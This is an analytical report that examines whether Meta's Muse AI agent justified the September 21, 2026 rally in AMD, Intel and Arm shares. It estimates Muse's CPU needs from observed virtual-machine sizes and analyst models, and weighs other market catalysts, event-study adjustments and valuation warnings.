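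This probably understates what Muse needs, because the web agents in that test fetched pages through an outside service, whose computers did much of the work. Muse has its own browser, so Meta's CPUs have to load the pages and run their scripts. Chang and colleagues tested an agent that operated a full graphical desktop, and the desktop accounted for more than 70% of the time. In five of the ten applications they tested, tools and other parts outside the language model took at least as much time as the model.

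But an agent can wait a long time for a tool without keeping a CPU busy. A browser may be waiting for a slow website, and some tools run on GPUs, as in an automated research agent that Chang and colleagues tested. Park and colleagues recorded processor use every second and found that the CPUs behind agents' tools were idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time while a tool was running. Data from more than 100 sandboxes at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, showed similar bursts of use. This is probably the most damaging result for the bullish argument, and two of the researchers who produced it work at AMD.

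Park and colleagues used Amazon's prices to estimate the cost of shutting down each sandbox after every tool call. The cost of running the sandboxes fell by 65%, but saving and restoring their contents so often raised the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving them on. A company might therefore keep many idle virtual machines in memory, though they could still share CPU cores. Amazon's prices are only a rough guide to Meta's costs because Meta runs its own data centers.

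Meta could also avoid some of the work by reusing web pages the agent has already fetched. Chang and colleagues studied 4,389 web fetches by a personal-assistant agent in commercial use, and 64% were for addresses the agent fetched more than once. If a thousand people are watching the price of the same coat, one check could in principle serve all of them. Meta's promise to keep each user's machine separate would make this harder, but a shared store of public web pages need not expose anyone's private data.

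Background tasks may also be lighter than the ones people start. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* covers a platform with over 10,000 GPUs, where agents started 35.8% of the tasks.

In that 2026 study, agents started lighter tasks on average than users did. A price check at 3 a.m. is an example of a light task an agent might start.

Evidence published after the rally suggests that one agent can't make much use of a processor with many cores. In November, Adiletta and colleagues replayed 39 recorded command-line tasks on an Intel desktop CPU. Going from one core to four made the CPU's part of a typical task at most 5% faster, and going from four to eight brought almost no further gain. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz gave a larger gain, about 15%. When eight agents ran at once with a core each, they slowed each other down. Demand for cores therefore depends mainly on how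 many agents are active at the same time.

The size of existing data centers doesn't show how many processors agents need either. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system for agents with nearly a thousand GPUs and at least a million CPU cores, but it doesn't establish that the agents needed all those cores.

### The CPU shortage story before September

Investors had been hearing about agents and CPUs for months. The CPU price rises reported in March were consistent with talk of a shortage, but higher manufacturing costs could also have caused them, and the rises did not show how much of the demand came from agents.

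Meta decided that month to become the first customer for Arm's in-house chip, committing to a CPU for this kind of work more than five months before it launched Muse. That commitment is better evidence of Meta's plans than the download charts are. But it also means that Meta may have arranged some of Muse's computing power well in advance, and investors who already expected those purchases had no reason to count them again in September. Muse could justify a higher share price only if it meant Meta would buy more CPUs than they already expected, or buy the same number sooner.

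### How AMD, Intel and Arm would each gain

New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so AMD and Intel can't quickly sell many more processors during a shortage. At first, much of their gain from extra demand would come from higher prices. Intel pays for its factories whether or not they are busy, so if it has spare capacity, each additional sale can add a lot to its profit. AMD also sells GPUs to Meta, so it could benefit from Muse's use of both kinds of chip.

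Arm earns license fees and royalties on other firms' products, including Nvidia's Grace CPU, which uses Arm cores. Selling its own chips brings in much more revenue per processor. For example, a 5% royalty on a $5,000 processor would be $250, while selling the chip would bring in the full $5,000. Arm would have to pay for manufacturing out of that, and it would compete with some of the companies that license its designs.

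Linux and web browsers run on Arm, AMD and Intel processors, so Meta could order Arm's chip instead of AMD's or Intel's. All three companies can gain if the total market grows enough, but an investor who expects each of them to get most of Muse's demand is counting the same servers more than once.

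## How much processor capacity Muse was known to use

On September 22, the day after the rally, the website Implicator noted that Meta had not disclosed how much CPU capacity Muse used or whose chips ran it, and that Monday's news coverage had not supplied these details. Estimates ranged from 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU, so investors buying into a CPU boom did not know its size to within a factor of ten.

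The hardware site Wccftech had reported the range from analysts' estimates. The range means little without a definition of "CPU", which can refer to a whole chip, one of the chip's cores, or a vCPU, the virtual processor assigned to a virtual machine. Many server cores can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, and a vCPU is usually one thread. A chip with 128 cores can therefore count as one CPU, 128 CPUs or 256 CPUs.

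A common design for an AI server has two CPU chips and eight GPUs. If each chip has 128 cores, the estimates compare with that server as follows:

| Meaning of "CPU" | CPUs per GPU in the server | What 4 to 40 per GPU would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 0.25 | 16 to 160 times as many |
| Core | 32 | From an eighth as many to a quarter more |
| vCPU (one thread) | 64 | From a sixteenth to five-eighths as many |

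Only the first row describes a boom. Counted in cores, most of the range falls below what such a server already has.

### What users saw on their own machines

The first useful measurements were published on September 25, so traders did not have them on September 21. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese article that compared users' findings with Meta's documentation, reported that several users' Muse machines showed 2 vCPUs and about 7.7 GiB (8.3 GB) of memory. One of these users also found about 100 GB of persistent storage. Roach (2026), in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*, reported that the machines ran on servers with AMD's EPYC 9D25 processor, which has 128 cores and 256 threads.

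Roach counts the two vCPUs as cores in the title. If each vCPU is a thread, as is usual, two equal one physical core. If Meta gave every user two physical cores, Muse would need twice as many processors as estimated below.

Meta has not guaranteed any of these figures. It has confirmed that each user gets a virtual machine, but it has not published a minimum amount of processor time or memory, said how performance holds up at busy hours, or explained whether paying users get bigger machines. Some coverage missed this, including *Muse需求传导至CPU，CPU交货期拉长至25-30周*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which said Meta had promised the 2 vCPUs, 8 GB and 100 GB.

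The number of vCPUs is also only the maximum a machine can use at once. Meta can offer users more vCPUs in total than its servers have threads, because most machines are idle at any moment. This is called oversubscription, and if too many machines are busy at once, some users get a slower computer. Memory and storage can be oversubscribed too. For example, a machine with a 100 GB disk need not take up 100 GB of physical storage until its owner fills it.

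The AMD servers were good news for AMD's shareholders but may be only part of Meta's fleet. Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud division AWS, AMD and Nvidia as chip suppliers, and Meta was also the first customer for Arm's own chip. The few users who checked could easily have been assigned to the same data center, or to the same type of server in several data centers.

### From users to processors

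This rough calculation is based on the observed figures and does not come from Meta or an analyst. With one thread per vCPU, a 256-thread processor can run 128 two-vCPU machines at once. The table shows how many processors Muse would need if every user's machine ran all the time, and if only a tenth of them ran at once.

| Muse users | Processors if every machine is running | Processors if a tenth are running |
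|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 5,500 | 550 |
| 1 million | 7,800 | 780 |
| 100 million | 781,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 million | 781,000 |

The first row is close to the real number at the time of the rally. 卜 reported that Muse had gained 700,000 users in its first ten days, and a Wallstreetcn headline on September 25 put it at under a million daily users. Downloads were much higher, but daily users are the better guide to the load on Meta's servers. *Muse引爆个人AI热潮 CPU成数据中心新核心* (2026), a Chinese news item from 中财网 about brokers' research, reported that downloads passed 5 million within 22 days of launch.

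At an assumed price of $10,000 each, 5,500 processors would cost $55 million. AMD's market value rose by about $91 billion on September 21. Investors were paying for future users, but even 100 million machines running around the clock would need only $7.8 billion worth of processors, a little more than AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter. That would be revenue before costs, and Meta would not need to replace the processors until they wore out or became obsolete. To justify AMD's gain with CPU sales to Muse alone, an investor would need to expect many more users, much larger machines, or both. An investor could also expect other companies to copy Muse, which would be a bet on agents in general.

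The calculation leaves out several things, most of which would increase the number of processors:

- **Browsers.** Meta runs Muse's web browser in a separate virtual environment, not on the user's own machine, so web tasks need processor time beyond the 2 vCPUs. If every running machine had a browser machine of the same size beside it, the number of processors would double.
- **Shared services.** Meta also needs servers to receive messages, store and back up files, check logins and start scheduled tasks. Their size is unknown.
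- **Spare capacity.** Operators leave room for busy hours and broken servers. If Meta planned to use 70% of its capacity, it would need 43% more processors than the table shows.
- **Oversubscription.** This works in the other direction. If four vCPUs shared each thread, Meta would need a quarter as many processors.

Together, these assumptions change the estimate about a hundredfold. A million users would need about 22,000 processors if every machine were running, each had a browser machine, and there were 30% spare capacity. They would need about 200 if a tenth of the machines were running, with four vCPUs per thread and no browser machines or spare capacity. Both cases are possible, but neither is likely.

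Memory might limit Meta sooner than processor time. If Meta reserved all 7.7 GiB for each of 128 machines, a single processor would need 986 GiB of memory. Oversubscribing the processor fourfold would raise this to almost 4 TiB, unless Meta took back memory that idle machines were not using. Unlike memory, storage stays in use when a machine is off, because Meta has to keep the user's files. A million users who filled their 100 GB disks would need 100 million GB, before backups.

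### An investor's estimate of 12.5 million cores

Freda Duan, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter, made a similar estimate based on how long people would use Muse. 卜 described the steps. Duan assumed 100 million daily users at two hours each. Since two hours is a twelfth of a day, an average of 8.33 million machines would be running at once. Duan assumed peak demand would be 2.5 times the average, or 20.8 million machines, and rounded this up to 25 million. Using the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as a guide to how many machines can share a core, Duan arrived at 12.5 million physical cores.

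That is half a core per running machine. Since 2 vCPUs normally take up one core, Duan was already assuming that two machines would share each core. On the 128-core processors that users saw, 12.5 million cores would be about 98,000 chips, fairly close to the 78,000 in the table for 100 million users with a tenth of their machines running. The results are close partly by luck, because Duan assumed more machines running at once, which raises the number of chips, but also more sharing, which lowers it.

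Duan thought the real number would probably be lower, because the CPUs behind agents' machines are usually almost idle even while the machines are on. The estimate of 12.5 million cores is better read as an upper limit for 100 million users than as a forecast of orders. However, that limit depends on the two-hour assumption, and background tasks could keep machines on for much longer than people spend in the app, though often with little to do.

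### Citi's model and the number of CPUs per GPU

On October 6 Citi published a more detailed model of Muse's GPU needs, which 龙 summarized for Wallstreetcn in *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？*. Citi assumes a typical user makes four simple requests a day and gives Muse 12 agent tasks, such as finding a restaurant, checking a calendar and drafting an invitation. Each agent task involves about eight calls to the AI model.

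If a simple request takes one call, this user makes 100 calls a day. Citi estimated that the user would need 0.0020 of an Nvidia GB200-class GPU, so one GPU could serve 500 such users. That is 173 seconds of GPU time per user per day, or about 1.7 seconds per call. For 100 million daily users, Citi estimated a total of 200,000 to 390,000 GPUs, worth $7 billion to $19 billion in one-time revenue for Nvidia. The lower GPU count works out to 500 users per GPU, and the higher count to about 256.

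An average of twelve agent tasks per person per day seems high for a free consumer app with 100 million users, many of whom will use it for simple questions, such as what the weather is. Twelve tasks would be a busy day for a human assistant with one client.

Combining Citi's 500 users per GPU with the 128 machines per processor tests the estimates that Implicator mentioned. The 500 users' machines would need 3.9 processors per GPU if they all ran at once, and 0.39 if a tenth did. The upper end of Citi's GPU range would roughly halve both numbers.

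Four chips per GPU is about what Muse would need if Meta left every machine on and never let two users share a thread. Forty chips per GPU would require about 20 vCPUs per user, ten times what users saw, so the top of the range does not fit Muse if it counts whole chips, unless Citi greatly overestimated Muse's GPU use. The range fits easily if it counts cores, because 4 to 40 cores per GPU would let 0.8% to 8% of the 500 machines run at once.

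Citi expected far fewer CPUs than 40 per GPU. It put the ratio at one CPU for every eight GPUs in training and one for every four in inference, moving toward one for one, or more CPUs than GPUs, for agents. These ratios appear to count chips, since a server with two CPU chips and eight GPUs has a ratio of 1:4. The next table shows the share of Muse machines that 128-core processors could run at each ratio, assuming 500 users per GPU and no sharing of threads.

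| CPU-to-GPU ratio, in chips | Citi's use for the ratio | Share of Muse machines that could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | Training | 3.2% |
| 1:4 | Inference | 6.4% |
| 1:1 | Where agents are heading | 25.6% |

At Duan's peak, with 20.8 million of 100 million machines running, Muse would need about 0.8 CPUs per GPU if the machines did not share CPUs. The GPU servers also have their own CPUs to manage the GPUs, and adding those at the inference ratio of 1:4 brings the total to a little over 1:1. Citi's ratio for agents is therefore plausible for Muse only if Meta shares its CPUs less than Duan expected. With Duan's two machines per core and 25 million machines, the total would be about 0.74 CPUs per GPU.

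Several other publications give almost the same ratios as Citi. *The Great Rebalance*, by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, put the CPU-to-GPU ratio in today's AI data centers at roughly 1:4 to 1:8. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* gave the same range for chatbots and a move toward 1:1 for agents. AMD profits if customers believe that agents need more CPUs, although it also sells GPUs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts read each other's reports and listen to the same companies, and none of these ratios comes from a count of the chips behind Muse.

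Chip counts also leave out differences between chips. Replacing a 64-core CPU with a 128-core one doubles the cores without changing the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Muse's AI model also may not run mainly on GPUs. Meta says its own MTIA chips handle billions of inferences a day, though it does not say how many are for Muse. If MTIA chips handle much of Muse's inference, Muse could have a very high number of CPUs per GPU because it has few GPUs.

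A high ratio isn't always good news for CPU makers, either. If people gave Muse three agent tasks a day instead of 12, each person would generate 28 model calls a day instead of 100. If the calls took the same amount of computation on average, one GPU could serve nearly 1,800 users. With a tenth of the users' machines still running, the ratio would rise from 0.39 to 1.4 processors per GPU, although Meta would need no more CPUs than before. An investor can't use the ratio to estimate how many CPUs AMD will sell without also knowing the number of GPUs.

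Citi also estimated that chatbot users need only 12.5% to 25% as much GPU capacity as agent users. At $10,000 per processor, 100 million Muse users would bring CPU makers about $780 million if a tenth of the machines ran at once, and $7.8 billion if they all did. Citi expected the same users to bring Nvidia between $7 billion and $19 billion. Muse could therefore bring Nvidia more revenue than it brings AMD, Intel and Arm combined, although investors had focused on its benefits for CPU makers.

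Citi expected the world's CPU market to grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, when CPUs for agents would make up 52% of it, or $156 billion. That would buy 15.6 million processors at $10,000 each, enough to run two billion machines of Muse's observed size at once without any sharing. More expensive processors would reduce that number, but the forecast still depends on agents doing far more than errands for consumers. Most of the demand would have to come from heavier work such as programming, or from agents that companies run all day.

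### Processors Meta already had

Meta had arranged for a lot of CPU capacity before Muse came out. 于 (2026) collected the public figures in *传媒行业海外AI瓶颈之二*, a research note from the Chinese brokerage Huafu Securities. In April Meta announced that it would add tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own server CPU, and said that agents were increasing its need for CPUs. In July AMD disclosed that Meta had installed millions of its EPYC processors.

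于 treated these figures as proof that the agent-driven expansion had begun, and recommended watching AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Arm and Amazon. The figures support the idea that Meta expected agents to need many CPUs, but they also make it less likely that Muse's early growth forced Meta to buy more. A million users with every machine running would need 7,800 processors, less than 1% of Meta's EPYC processors even if "millions" meant only one million. Duan's upper limit of 12.5 million cores for 100 million daily users is smaller than the Graviton agreement alone.

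Meta couldn't use all of this capacity for Muse, because the EPYC processors also run Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the Graviton agreement covers Meta's other agents. Outsiders don't know how much of either was idle. But any of this capacity that Meta did use for Muse would bring chipmakers no sales beyond those they already expected.

The Graviton agreement also limits how much AMD and Intel could gain. Amazon designs Graviton around Arm's cores, so Arm earns royalties on it, while AMD and Intel earn nothing. In *Meta is adding tens of millions of AWS Graviton CPU cores*, Mujtaba expected Meta to add more chips after its first order as its AI services grew.

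Muse ran into trouble early. In its September 25 headline, Wallstreetcn also mentioned degraded service and failed tasks, and attributed them to a shortage of computing power. This suggests Meta was short of some kind of hardware, but it could have been GPUs, MTIA chips, memory or browser machines. New services also fail because of software bugs.

### What shortages show about demand

Without figures from Meta, investors looked for signs of Muse in the supply of CPUs. Intel's chief executive said that the company could meet only half of the demand from companies building frontier models, the most advanced AI models. A chief executive is well placed to know what customers are asking for, so the remark is good evidence that they wanted many more CPUs than Intel could make. But it covers a group of companies and does not show how much of the demand came from any one product.

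Orders during a shortage can also exaggerate what customers need. Suppose a company needs 100,000 processors and fears it won't get them, so it asks Intel and AMD for 100,000 each. If each can deliver half, both suppliers report meeting only half of the demand, even though the customer has all the processors it wanted. No public information shows how much of this happened in September, but buyers of scarce chips have done it before.

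In late September, TrendForce reported that CPU delivery times had lengthened from the usual 16–20 weeks to 25–30 weeks, and named agents such as Muse as a cause. 卜 called this the first direct evidence from the supply chain that agents were affecting CPUs, but noted that TrendForce had not identified whether the delay came from making, packaging or testing the chips.

Waits for some CPUs were already long seven months before Muse. In February, Intel warned Chinese customers that some server CPUs could take up to six months, or about 26 weeks, to arrive, and prices for its server products in China had generally risen by more than 10%, RTÉ reported. AMD was quoting eight to ten weeks for some of its CPUs at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMD server CPUs reportedly suffering from supply shortages in China*. Intel's longest waits then were about as long as the average TrendForce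 reported three weeks after Muse.

Asia Business Daily's *GPU Fades, CPU Rises* explained in April that CPUs were scarce partly because contract manufacturers such as TSMC were giving priority to GPUs and phone processors, which earned them more. GPUs were also taking up the equipment for advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. New orders on TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines took 52 to 78 weeks, whereas CPU buyers had once waited only a week or two.

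A longer wait can come from more orders or from less production. Suppose a factory ships 100 processors a week and has 1,800 on order, so a new customer waits 18 weeks. The wait rises to 27.5 weeks if orders grow to 2,750, or if orders stay at 1,800 but the factory can ship only about 65 a week because some of its equipment is now used for GPUs. The CPU maker's sales rise in the first case but fall in the second, unless prices rise enough to make up for the lower output.

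Servers can also be late for reasons unrelated to CPUs. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that delivery times for BMCs, the small chips that let operators control a server remotely, had risen from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks because manufacturers preferred more profitable orders. A company waiting for BMCs can't use any extra CPUs it has.

Given the timing, Muse probably did not cause much of the delay. It had under a million daily users and needed perhaps 22,000 processors even on generous assumptions, while Meta alone had millions. Muse could have lengthened the wait only if Meta, or rivals planning similar agents, had ordered servers for a much larger future audience. This is possible, since companies order servers well before they need them. But in that case the delivery times would reflect the same forecasts that investors were already betting on, and would not be independent evidence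 that the users will come.

### What Meta would have to disclose

A few numbers from Meta would settle most of the dispute:

- The number of users' machines running at the busiest hour. This matters more than downloads or even daily users, because Meta has to buy enough capacity for the peak.
- How many vCPUs share a physical thread, and how much memory a typical machine really uses. These would replace the assumption of one thread per vCPU, which is probably the largest source of error in the calculation.
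- How many processors run Muse's browsers and shared services.
- Which companies' processors Muse runs on, and in what proportions, counted in cores as well as chips.
- How many of those processors Meta bought because of Muse, and how many it already owned or had on order.

Even the first two would narrow the range from a factor of more than 100 to perhaps three or four. The last matters most to shareholders and is the hardest to answer, since Meta buys servers for many services at once and may not keep a separate count for Muse. AMD's and Intel's quarterly results don't show the answer, because their data center revenue combines Meta's orders with those of every other customer.

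## How much of the rise can be credited to Muse

Reporters covering the session gave different reasons for the gains. Minutes after the close, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) attributed the gains in Intel, AMD and Arm to optimism about Muse. StockStory's midday report credited US-China talks, oil and Treasury yields, and did not mention Muse. *Intel, AMD und Co* (Völkl, 2026) gave German readers an explanation similar to StockStory's that included hopes that a UN meeting would calm the Middle East.

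Reuters' closing report, published in The Straits Times as *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026), mentioned Muse only as background to Meta's 11.4% gain. It linked the wider rally to oil, yields and signs that AI spending was still growing.

These explanations are partly guesswork. A reporter on deadline can see prices and headlines and call a few traders, but those traders don't know why everyone else bought. StockStory described the shares as jumping in the afternoon, but AMD was already up 9.62% at about 10:25 a.m. in New York, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体爆发，英特尔涨近9%，又一巨头市值破1万亿美元* (2026). That was nearly all of its gain for the day.

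### Other news that day

Some of the competing catalysts affected most shares, while others affected only one company. *美股半导体巨头，历史新高，盘中市值突破万亿美元* (中国证券报, 2026) reported market talk that Intel would work with the Taiwanese display maker AUO on advanced packaging. *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent* (Dina, 2026) reported that Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski had raised his price target for Meta's shares that morning.

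| News | Date | Shares most likely to gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10-year US Treasury yield fell below 5% | September 21 | Most shares, especially those valued for distant profits | The Straits Times |
| Brent crude oil dipped below $100 a barrel | September 21 | Most shares outside the oil industry | The Straits Times |
| The US and China prepared for a summit | Planned for September 28 | Chipmakers exposed to trade limits | The Straits Times |
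| Traders discussed an Intel-AUO partnership | September 21 | Intel | 中国证券报 |
| Wells Fargo raised its Meta target from $640 to $796 | September 21 | Meta, and perhaps its suppliers | Dina |
| Muse passed ChatGPT and Claude in Apple's download rankings | Within two weeks of launch | Meta, and perhaps CPU makers | Dina |

Traders had other reasons for optimism around that time: an expected state dinner for Presidents Trump and Xi, a possible deal between Intel and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, Nvidia's forecast that chip shipments would double in 2027, and Bank of America's higher estimate of the chip market's size in 2030. Reuters' closing report mentions none of them. The SK Hynix deal could help explain Intel's rise but not Arm's, and Nvidia's forecast should have helped Nvidia most.

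Nvidia's small gain is the best evidence that part of the rally was specific to CPUs. By about 10:50 a.m. Arm was up more than 12%, Intel 10% and AMD more than 9%, while Nvidia was only slightly higher, 中国证券报 reported. Cheaper oil, lower yields and friendlier relations with China should all have helped Nvidia too. The wider market also rose less evenly than one would expect from economic relief alone. Only 1.4 shares in the S&P 500 rose for each one that fell, and 29 fell to new lows while seven reached new highs.

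But economic news can move these shares a lot. StockStory reported that Intel gained 9.8% the previous Thursday, and credited the same fall in yields and oil prices that it cited on Monday. AMD rose 6.4% that Thursday. If StockStory was right about Thursday, Intel could rise nearly 10% without Muse. But Muse was already nine days old by then, so some of Thursday's buyers may have had it in mind.

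### Subtracting the sector's move

An event study is the usual way to separate news about a company from everything else that moved its shares. The researcher picks the event and a short window around it, often a day or a few days. They then use an earlier period, perhaps the previous 200 trading days, to estimate how the share normally moves with an index:

expected return = α + β × index return

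Here α is the share's average daily return when the index does not move, and β is its sensitivity to the index. A share with a β of 1.5 typically rises 1.5% when the index rises 1%. The abnormal return is the part of the share's return that the formula does not predict. The researcher compares it with the share's usual unexplained daily moves to see whether it is unusually large.

The simplest version sets α to 0 and β to 1, so it only subtracts the index's gain. The Straits Times reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed up 4.3% on September 21.

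| Company | Gain on the day | Gain minus the index's 4.3% | Value of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 9.95% | 5.7 points | $52 billion |
| Intel | 12.14% | 7.8 points | $45 billion |
| Arm | 17.16% | 12.9 points | $38 billion |

The remainders add up to about $135 billion. It would be wrong to call this the Muse effect. One reason is that the assumed β may be too low, since AMD and Intel are volatile shares and may well move more than the index on an ordinary day. With a β of 1.5, AMD's expected gain would be 6.45%, and its remainder would shrink to 3.5 points, or $32 billion.

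Subtracting the index also creates an error in the other direction, because all three companies belong to it and so part of their own gains is subtracted. Suppose each made up 6% of the index, a figure chosen for illustration. Together they would have contributed about 2.4 points of the 4.3% rise, and the other members would have gained only 2.4% on average. Measured against those other members, AMD's remainder would be 7.6 points, Intel's 9.8 and Arm's 14.8. A proper study would use a comparison group without the three companies, and probably without others that might sell hardware for Muse, such as Micron.

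Intel's remainder also includes any effect of the AUO and SK Hynix stories, which daily prices can't separate from the effect of Muse. Arm, which was selling Meta a chip of its own, had the largest remainder and no competing news in these reports, so it is the best case for a Muse effect.

Some of the remainder could be noise. StockStory counted 65 days in the past year when Intel moved by more than 5%, or about one trading day in four. If Intel's daily moves followed a bell curve centered on zero, that would imply a standard deviation of about 4.4%. Intel's 7.8-point remainder is 1.8 times that, and a move at least that large would happen by chance about one day in 13. This calculation understates how unusual the day was, because it compares the remainder with Intel's total moves, including those caused by the market. Even so, one share on one day is weak evidence. AMD and Arm add less evidence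 than they seem to, because investors often trade the three shares together.

### Nearly two weeks after the launch

Investors reacted quickly to Muse's launch on September 8. *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers* (Moadel, 2026) reported the gain in Meta's shares shortly before New York trading opened on September 9. In the first hour of that session, Arm and AMD were up more than 3%, according to 钛媒体's *费城半导体指数涨超1%*. But Marvell and Astera Labs, which make chips that move data around AI data centers, were up more than 6%, so investors did not yet seem to be favoring CPU makers. AMD gave up its gain within a day.

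The launch itself is a poor explanation for the September 21 rise, because investors who wanted AMD for the cloud computers could have bought it on September 9 for about $100 less. Muse's popularity is a better explanation. Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to a Chinese commentary on the rally by 于, and nobody could have known that at launch.

Other events may have hidden an earlier reaction to Muse. Safety warnings from the leaders of large AI companies had set off a global sell-off in technology shares a week before the rally, and the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates for the first time in three years. This makes it hard to choose a window for the event study. AMD gained about 22% between Muse's launch and September 21, but that period also includes the sell-off, the rate rise and the recovery from both. A one-day window avoids most of these effects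 but leaves out any effect Muse had on share prices in the previous week.

There was also bad news about Muse. Amazon blocked it from shopping on Amazon.com on September 20, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Dina dates the block to the day of the rally. Bishop's story appeared just after 11 p.m. in Seattle, when it was already Monday in New York, so traders there had more than seven hours to read it before the market opened.

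Amazon's block matters for processor demand because shopping is one of the tasks that keep an agent's browser running. If other large stores did the same, Muse would do less work, however many people downloaded it. Yu accused investors of ignoring the block and buying shares because of a story. Investors may instead have decided that Amazon would eventually make a deal, or that most of Muse's work lay elsewhere. The shares might have risen more without the block.

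### What the added value would have to buy

Arm has roughly 1.06 billion shares, and each rose by $47.29 on September 21, which added about $50 billion to its market value. AMD added $91 billion and Intel $70 billion, bringing the total for the three to $211 billion. Meta gained another $193.8 billion, according to 于.

Market value reflects profits over many years, so comparing it with one round of processor sales is unfair to the people who bought the shares. A better comparison converts the sales into yearly profit and applies a price-earnings ratio. If 100 million Muse users all had machines running day and night, with no sharing of threads, they would need about 781,000 processors. AMD's standard 128-core server chip, the EPYC 9755, had a list price of $12,984 when it launched in 2024. Large customers normally pay less than list price, but a shortage can push prices up.

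1. At $12,984 each, the processors would cost Meta $10.1 billion.
2. If Meta replaced them every five years, it would spend about $2 billion a year.
3. If chipmakers kept 30% of that as profit, a generous assumption, they would earn about $610 million a year.
4. At AMD's price-earnings ratio of 41, investors would value that profit at about $25 billion.

The $25 billion is less than a fifth of the $135 billion left after subtracting the index. If only a tenth of the machines ran at once, the value would fall to $2.5 billion. To reach $135 billion, Muse would need about 540 million users with machines running constantly, or 5.4 billion users, about two-thirds of the world's population, with a tenth of their machines running at once. Adding a browser machine for every user and 30% spare capacity would raise the $25 billion to about $71 billion. That is still only about half of the remainder,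 and it assumes that Meta would buy every processor new.

Meta also might not need to increase its budget. In April it told investors to expect capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, Dina reported. The $10.1 billion of processors would be about 7% to 8% of that amount, so Meta could pay for many of them by buying less of something else, possibly from the same chipmakers.

Meta supplied about 5.5% of AMD's revenue. If Meta permanently doubled its purchases from AMD, at AMD's usual profit margin, AMD's revenue and profit would both grow by about 5.5%. At an unchanged price-earnings ratio, the shares would rise by the same amount, which is very close to AMD's 5.7-point remainder. Crediting the whole remainder to Muse's own orders therefore means assuming that a 13-day-old app would permanently double Meta's purchases from AMD. Those purchases were likely to grow anyway under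 Meta's $60 billion AI chip agreement with AMD, but investors had known about the agreement since February.

Someone who bought on September 21 could argue that they were betting on agents in general over many years, not on Muse's own orders. 于 explains the bullish argument that programming was the only use of AI that had clearly created strong paying demand, and the world has only about 30 million programmers, while personal agents could reach billions of consumers. On this view, Muse's downloads mattered because they showed that ordinary people wanted an agent, and Google, OpenAI and others would have to buy processors for rival products.

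This argument fits the numbers much better. With the same 30% profit margin and price-earnings ratio of 41, a $135 billion gain requires about $11 billion a year in additional CPU sales across the three companies. If those sales didn't arrive until 2030, discounting at 10% a year would raise the requirement to about $16 billion. Citi later forecast that CPUs for agents would bring in $156 billion in 2030. Investors who already expected roughly that much would have had to raise their forecast by only about a tenth to justify the extra gain. A successful consumer agent from a company with billions of users could reasonably have that effect.

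But the same argument makes it harder to credit Muse with the rise. Investors had been hearing about agents and CPUs since at least March, and many of them would eventually have raised their forecasts because of some other product. Muse may mostly have affected when they raised them. The argument also relies heavily on 2.5 million downloads of a largely free app.

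## What the warnings of exuberance said, and the replies

Implicator complained that nobody had measured Muse's demand for processors, but most of the other warnings were about share prices, especially AMD's. Critics argued that AMD's share price had climbed too fast, that it was too high for the company's profit, that it depended on products AMD had not yet shipped in quantity, or that too few companies were holding up the market.

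### Price charts

A German article published on the day of the rally, *AMD-Aktie schießt auf neues Allzeithoch, doch das mahnt jetzt zur Vorsicht!* (2026), described AMD's record as a chart breakout, a rise above a price at which earlier rallies had stalled. Chart traders usually expect more gains after a breakout, since most people who wanted to sell at the old high have already done so. But the article urged caution, pointing to the summer, when chip shares fell sharply after a steep climb.

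By September 15 AMD had gained about 160% from its spring low near $190, according to *AMD-Aktie vor neuem Rekordhoch* (2026). By Monday's close the gain was 224%. But anyone who sold on the German warning missed some further gains. *Chart des Tages* (2026) reported that AMD reached another record in Germany, €580, on October 5 and matched it the next day.

A more precise chart warning came in June, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index stood 69% above its 200-day moving average, the average of its last 200 closing levels. Phillips (2026), in *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*, reported that panelists on an investing podcast called this gap unprecedented in 25 years. Chip shares had roughly doubled in the previous year, but a steady doubling would have left the index only about 30% above its 200-day average, so much of the gain came in the preceding few months.

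Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund manager Fidelity, replied on the podcast that "price might be understanding something you don't quite get." Investors as a group may know things about orders and profits that a critic looking at a chart doesn't. Chisholm also said that the gains in Nvidia and Micron shares matched the companies' actual earnings growth and that, based on history, chip shares had a 70% chance of beating the market over the next 12 months. Fidelity earns fees on funds that own such shares.

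Taken alone, Chisholm's remark could justify any price, including Cisco's in March 2000, shortly before the networking equipment maker lost most of its value. The comparison with earnings is a better argument, but it is weaker for AMD. Phillips put Cisco at more than 150 times earnings at its peak and the chip leaders of June 2026 at 11 to 26 times expected earnings. AMD was at about 41 times in September.

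### AMD's price and its profit

*AMD's Valuation Is Really Starting To Ruffle Feathers on Wall Street* (Sirois, 2026) set out the valuation warning on October 7, when AMD traded at $649.42, about 40 times the profit per share expected over the next year and about 161 times that of the past year. Analysts expected a profit of $15.58 a share in 2027.

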